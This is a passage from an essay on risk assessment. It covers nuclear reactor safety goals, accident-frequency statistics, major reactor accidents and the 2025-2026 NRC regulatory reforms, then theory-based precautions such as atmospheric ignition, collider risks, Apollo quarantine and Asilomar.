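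The NRC adopted its own safety goals in 1986. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, explain that nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. For society as a whole, its risks should be no greater than those of competing ways to generate electricity, or at least comparable. The NRC turned these aims into two numerical limits for people living near a plant:

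1. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from accidents of all kinds.
2. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the total risk from all other causes.

Each year, roughly one American in 2,000 died in an accident and one in 500 died of cancer, so the limits came to about one in two million and one in 500,000 a year.

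To check these limits directly, an analyst has to estimate how an accident would harm people, which depends on the wind and the evacuation. The NRC therefore often uses core damage frequency as a substitute for the cancer limit. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. A plant exactly at the benchmark would meet the cancer limit if an average core-damage accident gave a nearby resident no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer, since 2% of one in 10,000 is one in 500,000.

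The benchmark is 1,000 times looser than the European limit that Russell quoted in New Delhi, though he may have meant large releases, which are rarer than core damage. If 100 reactors exactly met the benchmark, together they would have about one core-damage accident a century, and the chance of at least one in 40 years would be 33%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has treated risk estimates as one part of a decision, alongside defence in depth, safety margins and compliance with its other rules. Its reforms are giving probability a larger role. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes a new optional licensing route in which probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is central. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would use frequency thresholds to decide which events belong in the design basis.

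Operating experience alone can't show that reactors meet the benchmark, because a fleet of 100 would have to run for 300 years without core damage. The NRC therefore has to compare the benchmark with calculated frequencies of core damage. The older requirements provide some protection against accidents that the calculations leave out.

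## Whether nuclear foresight worked, and what it cost

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, long enough to test some of the forecasts. International guidelines call for a core damage frequency of at most one per 10,000 reactor-years at old plants and one per 100,000 at new ones. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues calculate in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018) that if every reactor had met the stricter figure, there would have been an 86% chance of no core-damage accident in that time.

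### Four accidents or eight

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one every 1,900. Two happened at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), and one each at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989). The other three were at neighbouring reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

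Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years. They treat Fukushima as one accident and leave out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald, but include a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland. They estimate one core melt in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. Wheatley and colleagues count five, because they require at least 1% of the core to have melted and treat Fukushima's reactors separately. These counts exclude the reactor near Detroit whose fuel partly melted in 1966, because it was an experimental type. Researchers must make these choices themselves because the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no full public list of core-damage accidents.

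At a true rate of one in 100,000, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.152. If accidents are independent, the chance of exactly n when the expected number is m is

e^(−m) × m^n / n!

For eight accidents this comes to about six in a trillion, and allowing for nine or more barely changes it. The same calculation for each count gives:

| Count | Accidents | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 100,000 | Chance at 1 in 10,000 |
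|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 | 1 in 160 billion | 1 in 5,300 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 6 | 1 in 65 million | 1 in 210 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 54 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 16 |

On any of these counts, one in 100,000 is far too low as an average for the reactors that actually operated. The NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 fits the record better, and with only four accidents, the record doesn't rule it out at the usual 5% level.

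### Whether old reactors can test new ones

Raju counts Fukushima's three reactors separately because each contributed its own years to the total, which is reasonable for estimating an average rate. But the formula assumes independent accidents, and a single tsunami struck all three reactors, so counting them once is fairer for judging how surprising the record would be.

Pooling different designs is a bigger problem. The Saint-Laurent reactors used gas for cooling and graphite to sustain the chain reaction, and only the Soviet Union built reactors like Chernobyl's. Raju used the pooled record to test the makers' figures for two newer designs, neither of which had started up anywhere by 2012. Those figures were about one in 1.4 million for the French EPR and one in two million for the American AP1000. Even after allowing for safety to improve as much as fiftyfold as the industry gained experience,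 and counting Fukushima as a single accident, Raju put the probability that the EPR figure was right at about one in 100 billion. But the calculation applies the same smooth trend to every reactor, so a French accident in 1969 counts against a design with different cooling systems. The result strongly supports the conclusion that the industry's past record was much worse than one in a million, but it is of little use for judging any particular new design.

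Siu and colleagues at the NRC similarly argue that worldwide averages ignore differences between plants and the improvements made after each accident. American plants had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. That gives an estimate of about three in 10,000 per reactor-year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one in 100,000 to eight in 10,000. The final version of the *Reactor Safety Study* had put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, American plants had a 17% chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, so a single accident is not strong evidence against the study's estimate.

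By 2016, risk assessments of individual American plants also averaged about one in 20,000, and ranged from one in 250,000 to one in 10,000. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates these assessments use for pumps and other components generally agree with operating experience. This agreement is a good reason to trust the parts of the calculation that people can test, but it doesn't show that analysts have thought of every way components can fail together. The published margins of error usually leave out uncertainty about the model itself.

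The choice of model can greatly change a plant's estimated risk. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, found that Japanese plants report core damage frequencies about ten times lower than American plants of the same generation. For accidents that start inside the plant, the averages are roughly one in 400,000 and one in 42,000. Japan added emergency equipment after Fukushima, but according to an earlier assessment, one major addition only halved the risk. Narukawa and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap reflects several differences, including the failure data and modelling choices, and they warn against reading a low figure as a direct measure of safety.

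### Estimating the risk from near misses

Analysts can use precursors, or near misses, to test these assessments without waiting for more meltdowns. Suppose ten plants run for ten years each and have three near misses in total. Analysts judge that one had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to core damage, and that the other two had a 1 in 1,000 chance each. The expected number of core-damage accidents is then 0.012 in 100 reactor-years, or about one per 8,300 reactor-years.

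Wheatley and colleagues used this method to estimate that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They cite an NRC estimate of about one in 430 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979, and put the recent rate below one in 10,000, perhaps as low as one in 100,000 at the best plants. The early figure is probably somewhat too high because it counts the damage at Three Mile Island as certain once the accident had begun, although the valve that stuck open might have closed in time.

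This is the best evidence that reactors became safer, but it depends partly on the models it is meant to check. About 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 followed paths that the NRC's models didn't contain. The method can also miss rare disasters that begin outside the plant. Without the earthquakes and tsunami that struck Japanese plants in 2007 and 2011, the estimate for Japan, South Korea and India would look much like the American one, so an analyst using the method in 2006 would have had little warning of Fukushima.

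Records of smaller incidents show a weaker improvement. Rose and Sweeting estimate that known incidents and accidents fell from about one per 100 reactor-years in 1963 to one per 250 in 2010. The United States had 54 of them, but would have had about 15 at the rate seen elsewhere. American plants may have had more accidents, or Americans may have been better at finding out about them.

### Warnings before three accidents

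Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received a signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. Other readings seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started correctly. Core damage began after about two hours, and roughly half the core melted.

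People had foreseen most of this. The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified small leaks and human error as major risks four years earlier. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had made both reactors, warned in February 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The company had not passed his warning to the operators at Three Mile Island by the time their valve stuck.

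The last two barriers worked much better. The steel vessel held the molten fuel, although nobody had been sure that it would, and the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. Siu and colleagues put the release of radioactive iodine at 0.55 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) at Three Mile Island, compared with 130,000 at Fukushima and 1.2 million at Chernobyl. The AEC's old requirement to assume a large release inside the building probably did more to protect the plant's neighbours than any estimate of probability.

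The Chernobyl reactor had no containment building. Its power could rise as its cooling water boiled away, and inserting the control rods could briefly raise it further. Soviet specialists had seen the control-rod effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous it was. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. Estimates covering more of Europe are several times higher.

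Fukushima was a clearer failure of risk assessment. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had estimated the chance of core damage there at about one in a million per reactor-year, according to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. If every reactor in the world had been that safe, the chance of any core-damage accident by 2012 would have been only 1.5%. TEPCO's assessment left out earthquakes and tsunamis. It considered the loss of all power at one reactor, but assumed that a neighbouring reactor could supply electricity.

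The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing 12 together would be about one in 100 billion.

The defences at Fukushima Daiichi assumed a tsunami of about six metres, but in 2008, three years before the disaster, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that one of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for further study instead of building a higher wall. Japan's regulator had also told plants to review their earthquake designs under a stricter 2006 guideline, but that review was still unfinished in 2011. Japan had no guidelines for assessing the probability of tsunami damage.

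Distance and emergency planning limited the harm. The authorities began evacuating people about six hours after the earthquake, some nine hours before the first reactor released much radioactive material. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but the evacuation and the long displacement that followed contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, mostly among old people. At Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, one of four outside power lines survived, and the staff used it to bring every reactor under control.

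### Inspectors from other companies

The commission that investigated Three Mile Island wanted the industry to set and enforce its own standards. The companies gave that job to their new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years to watch people work. The institute grades plants from 1 to 5. It shows the grades to the companies' chief executives but not to the public, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

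Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, whereas most firms invited to join Fairbairn's boiler inspection service had at first stayed out. Three Mile Island had shown the nuclear operators that one company's accident could damage all the others, so each had a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. They also knew that the NRC could shut a badly run plant.

INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's plan for reopening was inadequate, and senior executives soon left. Peer review seems to have worked there mainly because a regulator with legal powers had acted first.

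Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year in the 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules and companies improved their equipment over the same years. Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented the next serious scare. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the cooling water.

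### What the rules did to construction costs

American reactors had become much more expensive even before Three Mile Island. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt rose 142% between plants completed in 1971 and those completed in 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants. He thought the main reason was growth in the number of reactors, because regulators had to make each one safer to keep accidents from becoming more frequent.

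Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, thought that changing regulations had roughly quadrupled the cost of a plant. New rules often arrived during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and pay interest on a plant that earned nothing. Some of this expense came from regulating too late, since many large plants were already under construction when the AEC tightened its rules on emergency cooling. Collingridge described this difficulty, though here permissive early rules made later control more expensive.

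Other researchers put less of the blame on safety rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72% of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules may still have contributed to those indirect costs, because they can create engineering and supervision work. Lovering and colleagues reported in 2016 that costs had fallen in South Korea, where companies repeatedly built similar reactors under stable regulation. Critics replied that the Korean figures had not been independently audited and that the study left out interest during construction. If the Korean figures are even roughly right, costs can fall under strict rules when those rules don't keep changing partway through a project.

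### Deaths from the fuel burned instead

Delaying a reactor can kill people if the utility burns coal or gas in the meantime. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from European power stations killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and about three from gas. A large reactor produces roughly 10 terawatt-hours a year. If a new safety rule delays the reactor by a year, the extra pollution would kill about 250 people if coal replaces its output, or about 30 if gas does.

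Suppose that the rule cuts the chance of core damage from one in 1,000 a year to one in 10,000, and that the reactor runs for 40 years. The rule then prevents 0.036 accidents on average. For it to prevent as many deaths as the delay causes, the average accident would have to kill about 7,000 people if coal replaces the reactor's electricity, or about 800 if gas does. A second rule that causes the same one-year delay and halves the remaining risk would prevent only 0.002 accidents, so the average accident would have to kill 125,000 people to offset the deaths from coal. The first rule might be justified once we include the cost of abandoned land and lost electricity, but the second almost certainly isn't. The objection doesn't apply if a rule causes no delay or if the replacement electricity is clean.

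Global estimates are much larger and less certain. In 2013 the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal. Sovacool and other critics objected that countries could have invested in renewable energy and efficiency instead of nuclear power. This objection is fair when applied to forecasts, but weaker for the 1970s and 1980s, when solar power was very expensive and coal was the usual alternative.

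Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that up to 9.5 million more people would have lived if nuclear power had kept spreading and getting cheaper as it did before the late 1960s. This is the strongest form of the case against nuclear regulation, but it assumes that an early trend would have continued for decades. Safety rules can account for only part of the shortfall from that trend, because growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis and high interest rates hurt any project that took ten years to build.

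The evidence is better on what happened when governments closed working reactors. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's closures after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, largely because coal plants ran more. In Japan, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi attributed at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher electricity prices, which led people to heat their homes less. Both estimates are of deaths from closing plants, but a government can require a higher sea wall without closing every reactor in the country.

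Accidents add little to the average cost of nuclear electricity. Wheatley and colleagues assume one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and an average cost to society of $100 billion, which comes to $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. They estimate that the corresponding harm from fossil fuels is several times greater. But the nuclear average includes a very small chance of a ruinous loss that would fall mostly on one country, and a government may reasonably pay extra to avoid that risk.

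### The American reversal

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide licence applications faster. The agency had nine months to propose the changes and 18 months to finalise them, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. That made the final deadline November 2026.

The most disputed proposal concerns small doses of radiation. The NRC has long used the linear no-threshold model, under which any dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The NRC sets maximum doses and also requires plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below them. The order required the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. In July 2026, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains, the NRC kept the model because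 the evidence doesn't support a threshold below which radiation is safe, but proposed to drop ALARA. Plants would instead have to take specified precautions as expected doses approached the limits.

The main dose limits would stay the same. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the NRC argues that ALARA led to subjective enforcement and to spending that did little for safety. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the change would make the rules clearer without lowering safety standards and help companies design new reactors. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said in KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that plants would keep trying to reduce doses. Plants have a financial reason to do this, because work in areas with more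 radiation takes longer and costs more.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) that the proposal would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". Lyman agrees with the NRC about the linear model, so their dispute is about how much to spend on reducing small risks. The limit for a member of the public is 100 millirem a year, which adds a fatal cancer risk of about one in 20,000 at the usual estimate of 5% per 100,000 millirem. People living near a plant typically receive less than 1 millirem a year from it, a risk below one in two million, and it makes little sense to spend heavily on reducing that further. But if the linear model is right, a plant that could cheaply halve a worker's dose should do so even when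 the dose is already legal, as the ALARA rule requires.

In March 2026 NRC officials expected to meet the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that by September the agency had scheduled the final radiation rule for 17 February 2027 and the final reactor licensing rule for 26 February. Both rules were still proposals in early December 2026.

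In October the NRC also approved a final rule that lets companies reuse safety evidence from test reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the military. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that supporters called the usual route slow and expensive, while critics feared that the NRC would rely on weaker reviews done elsewhere. The NRC answered that it would still evaluate each commercial plant independently. Commissioner Bradley Crowell had told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff, which makes that promise harder to keep. A second final rule, published on 3 November, sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. Campbell notes that the NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers.

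On 17 November the NRC also moved to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert committee that had recognised the China syndrome in 1966. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It would no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research, and it would lose its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee's chairman supports the change, and reviewing routine licence renewals may well waste experts' time. But that argument doesn't apply to the right to propose new rules, because the next overlooked accident may not come up in any application.

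### Whether a good record shows that the rules were excessive

American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident. This could mean that the rules work or that they are stricter than they need to be. As with the year 2000 repairs, we can't tell which from the clean record alone. The record is also a weak test of how safe the plants are, since the rule of three puts the upper limit on the accident rate at about one in 1,300 reactor-years.

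Evidence about particular rules is more useful. Accident precursors at American plants fell after Three Mile Island as the plants adopted new equipment, training and procedures required by the NRC, which suggests that at least some of these measures worked. Calculated risk at the Beznau plant in Switzerland also fell sharply after its owner spent about half a billion dollars on protected safety systems. Neither case gives much support for reducing radiation doses that are already tiny, and a regulator could drop some of the paperwork and still require emergency pumps.

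If the reforms did make accidents more likely, it would take a very long time to detect the change from the accident record. Suppose that 100 reactors each have a one in 20,000 chance of core damage a year, and that weaker rules double that chance. The chance of a decade without an accident would fall only from 95% to 90%. Changes in radiation doses would show up much sooner, because plants measure individual workers' doses, and changes in precursors could show up within a few years. Detecting either change depends on plants continuing to report doses and precursors, and the NRC's radiation proposal would reduce reporting in some circumstances.

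## Precautions taken on theory alone

Reactor designers could at least count how often pumps and valves failed. Sometimes people have had to judge a danger almost entirely from theory, with no accidents, near misses or broken parts to count. In two well-known cases, physicists concluded from theory that a feared experiment was safe, and went ahead. In three others, scientists or governments took precautions, and only one of the three dangers turned out to be real.

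### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

While designing the first atomic bomb, physicists worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy if they collide fast enough to react. If a bomb heated some air enough to start these reactions, and they released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the fire could spread around the world. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk, a remark quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

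Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a 1946 report from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They compared two rates:

1. **Energy gained.** Nobody had measured how easily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. The physicists had a policy of "exaggerating the dangers", so they assumed that every direct hit caused a reaction.
2. **Energy lost.** Hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent.

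Energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees, and no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. In a much larger fireball, the escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry off even more energy. Experiments gave some indirect support, since neutrons and alpha particles reacted with nitrogen at most about a sixteenth as readily as the physicists had assumed for two nitrogen nuclei. The physicists still called for more work because of the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

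The first test took place in July 1945, so the decision to go ahead relied on earlier versions of this calculation. The work required little more than a few physicists' time. Governments have since set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, the largest about 2,000 times as powerful as the first, and none ignited the air.

Los Alamos did seriously underestimate another bomb, the one tested at Castle Bravo in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of experts getting a high-stakes calculation wrong. The error was bigger than the safety factor of 1.6 in the ignition report. But the report's real margin was probably much wider, because Konopinski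 and his colleagues had deliberately overstated the danger, whereas the Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield.

### Collisions that had already happened in nature

Particle colliders raised similar fears half a century later. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State started up in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008. People worried about three possible disasters:

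- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. A collision could then tip a tiny region into a lower one, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- **Strange matter.** A collision might produce a strangelet, a clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and had a negative charge, one might convert the whole Earth into strange matter.
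- **Black holes.** A collision might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet.

No experiment had reached these energies before, but they occur in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for more than four billion years, many with far more energy than a collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy a world, the Moon should be gone. The cosmic-ray argument therefore relies on the absence of any disaster in far more collisions than a laboratory could produce.

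A clean record of past collisions is reassuring only if they resemble the new ones. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, the debris flies on at high speed and might leave before doing any harm, whereas the head-on collisions in a collider can leave slow debris behind. For RHIC, Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often this can happen. From that limit, they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of running RHIC.

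Because of survivorship, the problem behind the anthropic shadow, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the Earth's survival. The other planets haven't turned into black holes or strange matter, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This evidence is useful even if Thomas is right that survivorship needs no correction.

Vacuum decay needed a different argument, because it would reach us at the same moment as the light from whatever it had destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if decay happened often, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay struck a given region more often than once every 1.1 billion years on average, the chance of finding ourselves on a planet that formed so late would be below 0.1%. They divided this limit,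 about one in a billion a year, by 1,000, because the Brookhaven safety report had estimated that nature causes such events at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. This gave a collider risk of at most one in a trillion a year.

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that a passing black hole wouldn't stop a planet from forming in the same place later, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about black holes. This objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region permanently. His more serious objection is that, under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, nature causes these events only ten times as often as a collider, which would raise the limit to one in 10 billion. With 6.5 billion people alive, that is an average of 0.65 deaths a year, compared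 with 0.0065 at one in a trillion. Kent didn't find even one in a trillion reassuring, because the Earth's destruction would also prevent all future generations from living.

In 2008, Giddings and Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays and we would have seen the consequences. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, then either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

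Both colliders went ahead without a disaster, but that record adds almost nothing to the far stronger cosmic-ray evidence for their safety. By the rule of three, 25 years without a disaster rule out only a yearly risk above 12%.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

In remarks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues argue that a calculation like this gives only the chance of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

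P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in 1,000. The overall chance is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = about 0.000001

The total risk is then one in a million, or 1,000 times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A flaw could in principle have made the report overstate the risk instead, but correcting it would lower the estimate by at most one in a billion.

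We can estimate how often arguments are flawed. Cokol and colleagues calculated that if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted. The RHIC strangelet analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

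It is much harder to estimate how likely the disaster is if the argument fails, and the answer depends heavily on that number:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the LHC. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, so they wanted more analysis before the machine started.

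That demand seems too strong. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't usually mean that the danger is real. RHIC had run for five years on an analysis that ignored survivorship, and when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake, their limit on the risk was lower than the original. Ord and colleagues are still right that once a calculated risk is far below the chance of an error in the argument, making it smaller offers no further reassurance. It helps more to have other people check the work, or to find a second argument that doesn't rely on the same theory, since two arguments that share a theory can both fail if it is wrong.

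### Quarantine for moon germs

NASA faced a danger with far less theory behind it when it planned to land people on the Moon. Astronauts might bring home any microbes that lived there, and these might cause disease or outgrow life on Earth. Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless, and the evidence for danger was little more than an analogy with species that had caused havoc after reaching new continents. But nobody had examined a sample, and in 1964 a National Academy of Sciences conference concluded that life on the Moon couldn't be ruled out.

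Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, reports that George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed flights, told Congress in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was "one in a hundred million". At later hearings he said it was one in a billion, though no data could have supported either number.

NASA acted partly because the Public Health Service, which had legal power over anything that might spread disease, threatened to keep the astronauts out of the country. *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* notes that critics in Congress mainly objected to paying for a new building in Texas, not to quarantine itself. Congress provided $8.1 million for the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, where NASA would isolate the crew until 21 days after their exposure and test moon dust on plants and animals.

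That was a reasonable price if the quarantine worked. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. If contamination would have killed everyone, a risk of one in 100 million meant 36 expected deaths, and one in a billion meant 3.6. The building would have cost $225,000 or $2.25 million, respectively, for each expected death it prevented, in the dollars of the time.

But the quarantine had large gaps. According to the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), no American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas with the crew inside, so the astronauts had to open the hatch in the Pacific. The capsule also released air on its way down, and NASA rejected a filter because it would have weighed 30 pounds. The rules put the crew's lives ahead of containment, so staff would have broken quarantine in a fire.

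The laboratory leaked as well. Six technicians went into quarantine after two breaches following Apollo 11, according to NASA's official history, reproduced in Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. The historian Dagomar Degroot found that 24 workers were exposed, according to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic Luck*. After a glove tore during work on the Apollo 12 samples, 11 people went into quarantine, and some others ran away before the guards arrived.

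NASA dropped the quarantine in 1971, after samples from three landings had shown no sign of life. Apollo Explorer explains that in early 1970 a committee had recommended ending crew quarantine, but the Space Science Board kept it for Apollo 13 because that mission was due to land in a different type of terrain.

Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, concluded that the quarantine protocol looked like a success "only because it was not needed". Scientists at the 1964 conference had expected that quarantine might only slow the microbes down while people worked on a defence, but NASA told the public that it could protect the planet. Samples from Mars will raise the same problem. Researchers in a study described by McGill University argue that no laboratory on Earth can guarantee containment, and propose building one on the Moon.

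### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from another source. The lab planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, warned Berg that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg stopped. The following year a new method made it possible to combine DNA from almost any two organisms, which meant that many laboratories could soon run similar experiments.

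Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, describes what followed. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to suspend certain experiments, and apparently all of them did. In February 1975 an international conference at Asilomar in California ended the moratorium. It recommended stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and advised against some experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health made the resulting guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

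Nobody had seen an altered organism cause an outbreak, and the arguments about the danger were speculative. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that altered bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and so wouldn't spread. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium and then changed his mind. The main drawback was a delay of several months to promising research, followed by extra work and equipment.

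The danger from accidents in this research turned out to be very small. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. They relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in, and by 2015 few restrictions remained. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. The people who called for caution didn't necessarily think a disaster was likely, so the good outcome doesn't prove them wrong. Their calls for caution also led to better safety habits in laboratories, where many newcomers had never learned to handle microbes.

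The precautions might not have been enough if the danger had been real. Scientists bred weakened *E. coli* that were supposed to die outside the laboratory, but the bacteria were hardier than expected. Grace gives an example in which a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve that rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half the harm. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, they delay its destruction by only about a month.

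### Spray cans and the ozone layer

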